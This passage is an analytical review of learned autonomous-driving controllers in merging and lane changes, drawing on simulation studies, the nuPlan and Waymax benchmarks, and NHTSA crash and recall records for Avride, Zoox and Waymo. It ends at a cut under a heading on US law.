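Simulation can supply the missing interactions, but the simulated drivers need to respond realistically. In self-play, the other drivers do respond, but they are also learning. This violates a usual assumption of reinforcement learning, that the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of success, because those odds keep changing as the other drivers learn.

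A simple game shows how this can go wrong. A merging car can go or wait, and a driver in the target lane can yield or proceed. Each cell gives the merging car's reward first.

| | Driver yields | Driver proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car goes | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Merging car waits | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose two controllers start out aggressive, so neither the merging car nor the other car yields. Each then retrains against the other's latest behaviour, and both learn to yield because losing a little time is better than crashing. In the next round, each trains against a partner that yields, so both become aggressive again. Real training changes behaviour more gradually and rarely alternates this neatly, but experience with an earlier version of the partner can still be a poor guide to the current one.

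Training one side while the other stays fixed, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did, prevents this particular cycle. The outcome then depends on which side retrains first. If the driver in the lane does, it learns to yield to the merging car, and if the merging car does, it learns to wait. Either convention is stable, and neither causes collisions in self-play. But a merging car that has learned the first convention will crash into any driver who follows the second, unless one of them backs down. Good results in self-play show that the copies follow the same convention as each other, but people may follow a different one.

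A controller can also learn the wrong action from hand-written simulated drivers. With the rewards in the table, going is worthwhile only if the other driver yields more than five times in six, or about 83% of the time. If simulated drivers yield 95% of the time and real ones 80%, the controller will learn to go when waiting would be better. More training with the same simulated drivers will reinforce this error.

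Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to change lanes before a dead end, among 60 cars with gaps of 0.5 to 3 m, less than a car's length. It learned to edge into the next lane repeatedly until it found room. It succeeded in 80–90.5% of attempts, compared with 18–36% for planners that assumed the other cars would hold their speed. A planner with learned forecasts succeeded in 81–99%, but under a looser definition of success, and it took longer.

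The simulated drivers made nosing in unusually rewarding. They always slowed for a car directly in front of them. For a car slightly to the side, the simulation chose at random every 0.2 seconds whether each driver would slow down. Even a driver with a 10% chance of slowing each time had about a 65% chance of slowing at least once in two seconds. A real driver who has decided not to let anyone in will probably stick to that decision for longer than 0.2 seconds. The experiment shows that a controller can learn to negotiate by trial and error, but the persistence it learned may suit these simulated drivers better than real ones. Saxena and colleagues could not guarantee that their controller would avoid collisions, and they suggested adding an "overseer" to judge whether each action was safe.

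Driving conventions can also change after a controller is on the road. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) points out that how aggressively automated cars drive will influence how people behave around them. If the cars always give way, for instance, people may learn to cut in front of them, and recordings made before the cars arrived will not include this behavior.

### Moving to find out

If a driver's intention is invisible until there is something to react to, the ego vehicle can act first and observe the response. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. The planner gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver as well as for making progress, so it looks for small probing movements to which different kinds of driver would respond differently. Other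 planners have no separate reward for reducing uncertainty, but they take into account that they will know more after a probe and can then choose a better plan. They therefore probe only when the information seems useful enough to justify it.

Qi and colleagues measured how much each step toward probing helps. They ran five controllers 600 times each in a simulated merge with one other car, whose driver was cautious in half the runs and aggressive in the other half. A controller that planned for the worst case merged ahead of the other car in 1.0% of runs. One that considered several futures but ignored the other driver's reactions did so in 4.6%, and one that modelled those reactions did so in 24.6%. The two controllers that probed reached 43% and 47%, close to the 50% that a car would reach by merging ahead of every cautious driver and no aggressive ones.

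None of the controllers had a collision, but that is weak evidence of safety because the simulated drivers followed the same model that the more advanced controllers used to predict them. Computing time is another obstacle. The probing controller with the best overall score took 1.15 seconds per decision on a laptop, while the simulation required one every 0.05 seconds. Qi and colleagues trained a small network to choose the simplest adequate controller at each moment, and it chose the slow one in only 1.4% of steps. That cut the average to 0.31 seconds, still six times too slow.

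### Two merge experiments from 2026

Two recent studies compare probing planners with planners that probe less. Both are small simulations, and neither probing planner is a fully learned controller. Mustafa and colleagues use a trained network only for the forecasts, and the second study describes no trained component. The studies are therefore better evidence about the value of probing than about whether a controller would learn to probe from training.

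Mustafa and colleagues' planner starts with the ego vehicle's current plan and generates many random variations of it. It groups similar variations and, for one plan in each group, uses the forecasting network to produce several possible reactions by the surrounding cars. The network builds each reaction step by step, accounting for where the ego vehicle would be at each step. The planner scores every variation on progress, route-keeping and estimated collision risk, then averages the variations, giving much more weight to those that score better. It carries out the first step of the averaged plan and repeats the process. No term in the score rewards gathering information, but a plan that edges over early can make the forecast reactions more alike, which lowers the estimated risk.

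They tested the planner in nuPlan with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. The four rival planners used the same network and the same search, so only their treatment of reactions differed. These are the results for merging from an on-ramp, with 20 runs for each method:

| How the forecast treats reactions | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ego vehicle's plan | 2 | 11.5 s |
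| Assumes the ego vehicle keeps to its previous plan | 5 | 7.8 s |
| One most likely reaction to each plan | 4 | 7.5 s |
| Several reactions with fixed probabilities | 3 | 9.1 s |
| Several reactions with updated probabilities (the new planner) | 0 | 8.3 s |

The two fastest planners had the most collisions, which is consistent with the concern that counting on other drivers to yield is unsafe. The planner that ignored other drivers' reactions was by far the slowest and still collided twice.

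With only 20 runs, though, a planner that crashes in one merge out of ten would have about a 12% chance of recording no crashes. The cars also averaged only about 2.5 m/s or less, a jogging pace, so the results are little evidence of how the planner would perform on highway ramps. In a second test, merging into an adjacent lane, the new planner completed 75% of merges and its rivals completed 37.5–62.5%. Mustafa and colleagues also report 20 runs per method for this test, but 37.5% of 20 is 7.5 merges, so the true number of runs must have been different.

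Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, ran a larger test, with 500 merges per method, but only one other car. Their controller represents the other driver's character as a single hidden number and tracks both its best estimate of that number and the estimate's variance, *P*. It calculates a "clarity" score, 1/(1 + *P*), which approaches 1 as the uncertainty shrinks. Low clarity counts against a plan, which encourages probing. It also enlarges the required safety margin, which applies to the average of the worst 5% of predicted outcomes. As the estimate improves, the incentive to probe and the extra margin both shrink, and the car proceeds with the merge. The planner can still violate the margin, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

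The new controller collided in 1.2% of merges and took 5.97 seconds on average. Its closest rival, which also probes, collided in 1.4% and took 5.50 seconds. That is six collisions against seven, too small a difference to suggest that either is safer. The other three methods had between 8 and 16 collisions. The new controller completed the most merges, 94.6% against 92.6% for the closest rival, but the new controller's solver took 0.32 seconds when a new decision was due every 0.1 seconds.

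Wang and colleagues also removed parts of their controller to see what each contributed, using 2,880 runs across merges and intersections. A version that treated its best guess about the driver as the truth was fastest, at 5.0 seconds, but collided in 5.6% of runs. A version with a fixed safety margin collided least, in 0.5%, but took 7.9 seconds and succeeded in 86.7%. The full controller, which probes and adjusts its margin, collided in 0.9%, took 5.6 seconds and succeeded in 92.9%. Compared with the fixed-margin version, it saved more than two seconds and completed more manoeuvres, but it didn't reduce collisions.

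## How often do learned controllers fail in simulated traffic?

Published failure rates for learned controllers in simulated traffic range from eight collisions per kilometre to one incident in 3 million kilometres. Much of the difference comes from how long the controllers trained, what controlled the other cars and what the researchers counted as a failure.

### Controllers with a month of practice

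Xu and colleagues measured how often learned controllers collide when no checker intervenes. They trained 30 controllers by reinforcement learning, half on a map of a roundabout and half on a map of an intersection, both in Aachen, Germany. Each controller then drove on both maps, in three one-minute runs per map. Copies of the same controller drove every vehicle in a run, 16 on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. The vehicles broadcast their positions and routes to each other.

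Each of three penalties for danger was used to train ten controllers. The first penalized driving close to the lane edge or having a short time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and direction. The second penalized actions that would use up the safety margin too quickly in the next tenth of a second. The third penalized an action as soon as braking to a standstill would no longer keep everyone safe.

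| Penalty for | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| a short time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| losing margin too fast in the next step | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| reaching a point where braking is too late | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Compared with the first penalty, the third cut collisions by 94% on the training map but only by about half on the unseen map, where every controller still collided. Xu and colleagues added a checker for this reason, and it prevented every collision in their later tests.

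These rates overstate how often vehicles crash, because a "collision" includes touching a lane boundary and a crash between two vehicles counts twice. The best rate, 0.05 collisions per km, is also based on very little driving. If the controllers drove as fast in the test as in training, the ten safest covered about 140 km on their own maps and had about seven collisions.

Each controller also had only four to five weeks of driving experience, added up across all the vehicles, and all of it was on one map. The experiment is good evidence that safety learned this way doesn't carry over to a new road layout, but it doesn't show whether much longer training on many maps would fix that.

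Imitating human driving doesn't guarantee a better result. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that VAD, an end-to-end network, had 117 collisions on 220 simulated routes, or 8.19 per kilometre. VAD covered only about 14 km, an average of 65 m per route, so the rate mostly reflects a few difficult moments.

The same study shows that a collision count can mislead, because a controller can avoid many collisions by not driving very far. It added a layer that adjusts the network's plans and tested it on 36 routes, with and without a term that favours progress. Without the term, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the number of completed routes also fell, from 22 to 15.

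### Dangerous scenes with a way out

A fair test of a dangerous situation has to leave the controller some way to get through it safely. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, built five-second scenes with this in mind. They started with an ordinary scene and altered one vehicle's movements as little as possible until it endangered an ego vehicle that did not react, for example by cutting in too close or braking hard in front of it.

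Their program then worked out a response for the ego vehicle that could begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the danger became visible. Separate checks accepted the scene only if this response avoided all collisions other than being hit from behind. The program used the altered vehicle's future movements, which a real driver wouldn't know, so Zeng and colleagues also tried a response that needs no foresight. In each of 284 accepted cut-in and braking scenes, braking in lane after the delay avoided the collision and required a deceleration of no more than 2 m/s².

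Two planners that learn by imitation, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, each drove 100 accepted scenes from the nuScenes collection and 100 from the CommonRoad collection. Each planner drove every scene four times. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the road.

| Planner | Collection | Failures, dangerous scenes | Failures, original scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | nuScenes | 6% | 0% |
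| Flow Planner | nuScenes | 17% | 2% |
| Diffusion Planner | CommonRoad | 13% | 3% |
| Flow Planner | CommonRoad | 18% | 4% |
| Reactive planner, for reference | CommonRoad | 8% | 1% |

In nearly all the additional failures, the planner was at fault in a collision with the altered vehicle. These crashes were avoidable, because the checks had removed scenes where a collision was unavoidable. They are weaker evidence that learning caused the failures, since the reference planner also failed in 8% of its scenes and the margins of error overlap.

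The two learned planners' failure rates differed more in harder scenes. When the vehicle ahead braked to a stop and left less room, Flow Planner failed in 42% of 64 nuScenes scenes and 57% of 82 CommonRoad scenes, while Diffusion Planner failed in 11% and 28%. In 62 scenes where a vehicle cut in and then stopped, Flow Planner failed in 58% and Diffusion Planner in 15%. These scenes were still survivable. The most demanding nuScenes braking scene required braking at 4 m/s², about half what tyres can deliver on a good surface.

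The low failure rates in the original CommonRoad scenes are partly due to selection. Those scenes started from Diffusion Planner's plan, and Zeng and colleagues discarded 37% of the candidates because that plan collided or left the road before any alterations. The tests also cover only one side of a merge. In the cut-ins, the ego vehicle is the car behind. It never changes lanes in any scene, and no scene takes place on a ramp.

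Zeng and colleagues then used their scenes for training, a more direct test of whether better data can solve the problem. They tested retrained versions of Diffusion Planner on 616 difficult scenes. A version retrained only on its old data failed in 36.8% of them. Adding the ordinary scenes raised that to 40.5%, and adding the dangerous ones lowered it to 34.0%. Failures fell to 26.7% when the example responses also kept a headway of 1.5 seconds, and harder braking scenes brought them down to 24.2%.

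So training on the right examples helps a good deal, but more routine driving may not help at all. The safer planner also drove more cautiously in the ordinary versions of the scenes, where its progress fell by about 4% of the distance the human driver covered.

### A top score without changing lanes

Most comparisons between planners use nuPlan, which puts them into scenes from recorded city driving. A planner scores between 0 and 100 in each scene, based on progress, comfort, keeping a safe distance and other criteria, but an at-fault collision reduces the score to zero (*Mosaic*, 2026). The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

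In 2023 the team that won nuPlan's planning contest produced PDM-Closed, a simple rule-based planner that beat the learned planners of the time. It uses IDM to propose several ways of following its lane, simulates each one and picks the best. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), which introduced Flow Planner, gives these scores for a standard set of 1,118 scenes and a hard set of 272:

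| Planner | Standard, replayed traffic | Standard, reactive traffic | Hard, replayed traffic | Hard, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 90.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Flow Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.3 | 92.4 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Recording of the human driver | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |

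Two years after the contest, the learned planners still trailed PDM-Closed in the standard scenes unless rules refined their output. They did better than PDM-Closed in the hard scenes with replayed traffic, but the hard set consists of scenes in which PDM-Closed had done worst, so it was bound to score poorly there. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), another rule-based planner, a textbook method that scores a grid of candidate paths, reached 79.3 in the hard scenes with reactive traffic. Both learned planners scored lower when rules did not refine their output.

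We can't learn much about merging from these results. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAH-Drive* that PDM-Closed can't change lanes at all. It still comes close to the top of the standard set, so those scenes must seldom require a lane change. PDM-Closed also has the advantage of choosing between its proposals with a copy of the benchmark's scoring formula.

A newer benchmark, interPlan, adds accidents, roadworks, jaywalkers and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. In tests by Fan and colleagues, Diffusion Planner's lane-change score fell from 41 in light traffic to 22 in medium and 17 in heavy, as one would expect if interaction is the difficulty. But PlanTF, another learned planner, did best in heavy traffic, with scores of 50, 40 and 73. PDM-Closed scored 62 at every density, presumably because staying safely in the wrong lane still earns most of the points.

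The overall interPlan scores also differ between studies. Fan and colleagues gave Diffusion Planner 24, while the Flow Planner study gave it 52.9. The researchers may not have run the same test, since the Flow Planner study used 335 scenes and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes interPlan as having 80. The difference of nearly 29 points is larger than many of the gaps between planners, so it would be unwise to rank them by these results.

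In one nuPlan merge, Diffusion Planner moved left in front of a faster car coming up from behind, and the two collided. In the same scene, Flow Planner began to change lanes but went back because there was too little room. Flow Planner's developers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common this kind of failure is.

### Apple's 9,500 years of self-play

The best case for more training comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers. That is about 9,500 years of driving, roughly 100,000 times as much as each of Xu and colleagues' controllers had. The training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and, at Apple's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, cost less than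 $8,000.

One small network controlled up to 150 road users at once on each simulated map. Apple gave each of them different reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. This partly answers the worry that simulated drivers never do anything reckless. When controlling one road user, the network could not see the others' goals or reward weights, so it had to cope with whatever they did. During training, Apple also discarded up to 80% of the data, mostly routine driving, to concentrate on unusual moments.

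Merging improved slowly. Apple's researchers tested it with an obstruction that forced several highway lanes into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After about 3 million km, cars in the farthest lane only sometimes got across, and after 90 million km all of them got through without incident. The cars needed the full 1.6 billion km to master merging three streams of traffic without signals. Three million km is a lot of driving by most standards, so a researcher might have stopped there and concluded that self-play can't teach merging.

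In a long test in the same simulator, the finished controller averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers and one crash of any reported kind per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But they made the test easier than the training by setting every driver to prioritize safety, reducing the random disturbances to the cars' movements and letting the controller act more often. The distance therefore measures how well careful copies of one controller drive among themselves, at an average speed of about 20 km/h.

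Results with unfamiliar drivers are also good, though much less extreme. In nuPlan, the controller had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and Apple's researchers blamed the controller for none of them. Nine came from sensor noise or from cars that appeared on top of it, four from pedestrians who walked into it, and two from drivers who ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged five of those to be avoidable and the controller's fault.

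Each of those scenes is shorter than 100 m, so the Waymax test covered at most about 4,400 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 900 km. The scenes probably contain more interaction than ordinary driving, and five collisions is a small sample, but the rate is still far higher than one incident in 3 million km.

### Can others repeat it?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Apple's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the controller on real roads. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Apple's. The first trained on 630 years of driving and collided in 4.3% of scenes in Waymax. The second, which had a more modern design, trained on 57 years and collided in 2.2%. Apple's controller collided in 0.4%. The amount of training therefore isn't the only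 thing that affects the collision rate.

Sisask and colleagues looked at 56 of the Waymax failures. In 14% the controlled vehicle hit a vehicle that had braked, and in 11% it moved into the lane of another vehicle, which hit it from the side or behind. They concluded that their controllers relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. Other failures did not involve negotiation. In some, the controlled vehicle clipped the road edge, and in a fifth of cases another vehicle appeared in front of or inside it.

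A second test shows where the reliance on cooperation may come from. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 meetings in which a car on a side road was supposed to give way to a car on a main road. Copies of the same controller drove both cars and never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the main-road car gave way instead. The copies had settled on a convention that worked between themselves but contradicted the traffic rules. A human on the main road would expect to go first, and a controller trained this way might pull out in front of them.

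More recent work tries to correct this with human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human data. *SPACeR* (2025) gives the controller an extra reward for driving as a model of human behaviour would. *TerraZero* (2026) points to a different weakness, Apple's use of only synthetic maps in training.

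### What the simulated traffic changes

Replayed cars can't react to a controller, so they can make it look worse than it is by failing to yield. They can also make it look better. If the driver in the recording slowed to let somebody in, the replayed car slows again, even for a controller that cuts in dangerously.

Simulating reactive traffic introduces its own errors. On nuPlan's standard set, recorded human driving scores 93.5 when the surrounding cars replay their recorded motion and 80.3 when those cars follow IDM. The human driving is identical in both cases, but it scores lower with IDM because the recorded driver can't respond when a simulated car does something new.

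nuPlan's IDM drivers are also unusually orderly. They keep to the centre of their lane and respond to the vehicle ahead, so they do little of the negotiating that makes merging hard. PDM-Closed benefits both from this orderly traffic and from planning with the same formula that controls it. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with more realistic reactive drivers, the rule-based planners' scores fell and the learned planners' scores rose, so some of the rule-based planners' lead in nuPlan was an effect of the simulator.

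Careful drivers make any controller look safer. During Sisask and colleagues' training, 49% of collisions involved at least one of the 10% of drivers with the weakest penalty for crashing. If drivers met at random, about 19% of pairs would include such a driver. Setting every driver to prioritize safety, as in Apple's long test, should therefore prevent many collisions without improving the controller.

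Most of these tests also don't require the controller to detect other vehicles from sensor data. Sisask and colleagues gave their controllers the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, including ones that a wall would hide from a real car. Apple added noise and hid some objects, but its controller never had to find a car in a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* begins to address this by training on simulated camera images, though rendering them increases the computation needed for each simulated kilometre.

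Tests built from dangerous scenes do not measure how often those scenes occur. Flow Planner failed in 17% of the dangerous nuScenes scenes. If a car encountered one of them every 10,000 km, that would mean a crash about every 59,000 km, but if it encountered one every million kilometres, it would crash about every 5.9 million km. Zeng and colleagues did not estimate that frequency, so their failure rates cannot be converted into crashes per kilometre.

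## What has happened on public roads, and what do regulators require?

Automated cars on public roads encounter dangerous situations at their real-world frequency, and US companies must report many of the resulting crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The reports describe what each car did but rarely which part of its software went wrong, so they are better evidence about automated cars in general than about learned controllers. The case most relevant to merging involves Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas.

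### Sixteen crashes with an operator at the wheel

On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into Avride's driving system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the opening document, covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving Avride's fleet of about 200 cars. Investigators watched video of every crash. In some, the Avride car changed lanes into a vehicle alongside it or into that vehicle's path. In others, it failed to slow for a vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or entering its lane, or it hit a stationary object that partly blocked its way. NHTSA wrote that the cars' performance might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

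The crashes damaged property and led to one alleged minor injury. In December 2025, an Avride car in Dallas scraped the open door of a parked pickup. According to Avride's report to NHTSA, republished in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, nobody at the scene mentioned an injury, and Avride first heard of one from the other party's insurer in January.

A crash in February looks more like a failed merge. According to the report on Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car was moving at about 3 km/h in slow traffic in Dallas when it began to change to the left lane. Its left front touched the right rear of a pickup that had mostly passed it in that lane. If the car had waited another second or two, the pickup would probably have been out of the way.

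An operator sat in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes, but KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) notes only one in which the operator tried to intervene. This is less surprising given how little time an operator has to stop a bad lane change. Two cars side by side in 3.5 m lanes have roughly 1.6 m between them. If a lane change takes 3 seconds, the car moves sideways at about 1.2 m/s on average and reaches its neighbour after about 1.4 seconds. In that time the operator must notice the movement, see that the lane is occupied and turn the wheel. Human supervision works much better when a car hesitates than when it promptly starts a bad lane change.

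Avride told Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site, that its cars were mostly travelling at low speeds and that other road users had set off many of the crashes. It also said that its incidents per mile had fallen steadily, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. These claims may all be true, but NHTSA's complaint was partly that the cars failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane, and a competent driver avoids many collisions that others start.

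### A recall for software already replaced

Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles on August 19, 2026. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company wrote that its system could veer, merge or otherwise move into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving it enough room. The system could do this with little warning, with or without the indicator on, and leave the operator too little time to prevent a collision.

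In a one-sentence explanation, Avride attributed the problem to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system might carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This is hard to interpret, but it may mean that the limits on sideways movement applied only in some situations and that the system rated its bad manoeuvres as good. If so, a safeguard that stepped in only when the system's confidence was low would not have prevented these crashes.

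Avride responded to the crashes with three software updates. Together they constrained sideways movement, restricted which lanes the car could move into, and stopped it from changing lanes when the software identified a potential conflict. Blocking a lane change in this way is a veto, which is the basic idea of a checker. Nothing in Avride's description suggests that the veto depends on a proof of safety or runs separately from the software that proposes the lane change.

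Avride released the updates between January 5 and March 26, and had installed the last of them on every car by April 27, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. The recall mostly documented a repair the company had already made. Another update, released in July, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. It had reached 60% of the fleet by August 8.

NHTSA and Avride give different crash counts. NHTSA's opening document lists 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the same report, which leaves 16 crashes. Avride wrote in its filing that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents. Neither document explains the difference, though Avride may have included crashes that it reported after NHTSA drew up its list.

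The second disagreement is over which software versions had the defect. Avride recalled every version before the July release, but NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), covers only versions before RC-01-05, the first of the three updates. If the letter is right, that update fixed the problem, but Avride says it took all three. The February crash doesn't show which account is right, because Avride's crash report gives the software version only as "v1.0".

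### Lane changes after the fix

Avride seems to label its software by date. RC-03-26, the last of the three updates, came out on March 26. In April 2026, an Avride car in Austin running RC-03-27, apparently one day newer, came up behind a work truck blocking the right lane. According to the report on Platform Aeronaut, the car signalled, began to move left and hit the side of a pickup that was driving straight ahead in the left lane. The report gives the car's speed as 11 mph (18 km/h).

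Avride had designed the updates to prevent this kind of lane change. Its report gives no reason for the failure. Either the software did not recognize the pickup as a potential conflict, or it recognized the conflict and moved over anyway. The first explanation would be more worrying for advocates of checkers, because a checker cannot veto a dangerous lane change if the information it receives does not show the conflict.

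In a similar crash in June, an Avride car in Dallas turned left from a lane that was not for turning and touched an SUV travelling beside it, according to Platform Aeronaut. The car was moving at about 6 km/h, and neither vehicle was damaged.

In two crashes in May, both described in reports on Platform Aeronaut, the Avride car did respond to the conflict, but only after it had started to move over. In one, the car behind pulled left to overtake just as the Avride car was moving left. Both braked, and a box truck ran into the back of the overtaking car. In the other, an Avride car and a car that wasn't indicating entered the same middle lane from opposite sides. The Avride car and the traffic behind it stopped, and another vehicle then ran into the back of a second Avride car in that traffic. Braking prevented the collision that the software had detected, but it left the vehicles behind with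 less room to stop.

Platform Aeronaut also has reports from May and June in which, by Avride's account, the other driver was at fault. In one, an SUV changed lanes into an Avride car without signalling. In another, an SUV pulled out of a parking lot into the side of an Avride car, and the operator tried to avoid it but couldn't.

These reports don't show whether the updates reduced the rate of lane-change crashes. Working that out would require the number of kilometres driven before and after the updates, and how many of the original 16 crashes happened during lane changes. But the April crash is hard to reconcile with Avride's statement in August that the updates had resolved the problem on every affected car.

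### Was a learned controller responsible?

Avride's filing doesn't state whether a learned component caused the bad manoeuvres. Avride's web page *Universal driver* describes a classical modular system that uses neural networks for forecasting. The planner weighs "multiple factors" to choose a speed and trajectory, which could describe a trained network or a hand-written formula.

Avride has advertised for a *Machine Learning Engineer, Motion Planning & Prediction* to train and deploy models for both tasks and to apply new work in imitation learning and reinforcement learning. This suggests that Avride is at least working on learned planning. The advertisement doesn't show what software the cars in Dallas and Austin were running, and a wrong forecast from a neural network could also have led a conventional planner to steer into an occupied lane.

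The Avride crashes therefore can't count as confirmed failures of a learned controller. But they are evidence that automated cars in ordinary city traffic make the mistake this debate is about, and that it can happen too quickly for a supervisor to correct.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025. That August, one of its robotaxis had made too wide a right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox monitored its fleet until early December and found 62 cases in which a car had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection, none of which led to a collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox listed causes including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

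Better training of the planner might fix the clumsy attempts, but it would do little about the other two causes. A flawless planner will still steer round a waiting car if the perception software has labelled it as double-parked. This is a modest argument for checking actions, because a rule against entering the opposing lane without room to leave it again could stop the most dangerous of these manoeuvres whatever their cause, provided the car had correctly detected the lane and what was in it.

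### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record is the best evidence that automated cars can be safe in traffic. Its cars have driven 170.7 million miles (275 million km) without a human driver, according to the technology website Live in the Future, which also reports Waymo's claim that they have 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo uses the human crash rate in the cities where it operates as its benchmark. In a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where drivers constantly have to work out who will go first.

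The same website estimates about 2.0 crashes of any severity per million miles for Waymo and 1.82 for human drivers, which seems to contradict the company's claim. The human rate is about 6 million crashes a year divided by 3.3 trillion miles. That crash total omits many minor bumps that people never report, whereas Waymo has to report even trivial contacts. The total also counts a crash between two human drivers once, although the mileage includes both drivers' miles. Serious injuries are a fairer comparison because few go unreported.

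Avride's estimated rate on the same list is 10.7 to 21.3 crashes per million miles. That is high enough to suggest a real difference from Waymo, but the mileage is a guess, and the rate includes only the 16 crashes that NHTSA had singled out.

NHTSA's own analysis covers only automated cars, unlike Waymo's comparisons with human drivers. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) classified 1,493 crashes that companies reported between July 2021 and June 2025. Among the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, the most common types were rear-end crashes (31%) and sideswipe or angled collisions between vehicles going the same way (21%). The automated car was in front in 97% of the rear-end crashes. It was stationary in about 60% of all crashes with the automated system engaged.

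Few of the crashes in these figures happened while the automated car was changing lanes. Another vehicle struck an automated car in 263 same-direction sideswipes with the system engaged, and the automated car was changing lanes in roughly ten of them. In another nine sideswipes, the automated car struck the other vehicle. These numbers are reassuring, but they combine all companies and don't account for how many lane changes the cars made. A company whose cars rarely changed lanes would have few lane-change crashes even if its cars changed lanes badly.

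The categories can also obscure a bad merge. In the ramp example, if the follower speeds up and hits the ego vehicle, the crash counts as a rear-end collision in which another vehicle struck the automated car. The data provide little evidence about highway merging, because the average speed limit at the crash sites was 30 mph (48 km/h).

Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 because of how its cars behaved around freeway construction zones. In the recall filing (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo wrote that its system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The company restricted its freeway driving while it looked for the causes.

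In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

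Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals at intersections. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while another report gives 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, and it was still developing a remedy.

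Waymo uses learned models in the parts of its system that matter most for merging. According to Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told an interviewer that Waymo had applied transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to "behavioral prediction" and "decision-making". Waymo also runs the separate layer that verifies each trajectory. Its low rate of serious crashes is therefore good evidence that a learned system with other safeguards can outdo human drivers on city streets, but it can't show how much of that is due to training and how much to verification. Waymo could help answer that by publishing how often the layer rejects a trajectory and what would probably have happened without the rejection.

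The freeway incidents suggest a limit to the verification. Waymo has said that the layer checks trajectories against traffic law, yet the cars drove in closed lanes, which is illegal. The most likely explanation is that the layer had no information that the lanes were closed.

### What US law requires

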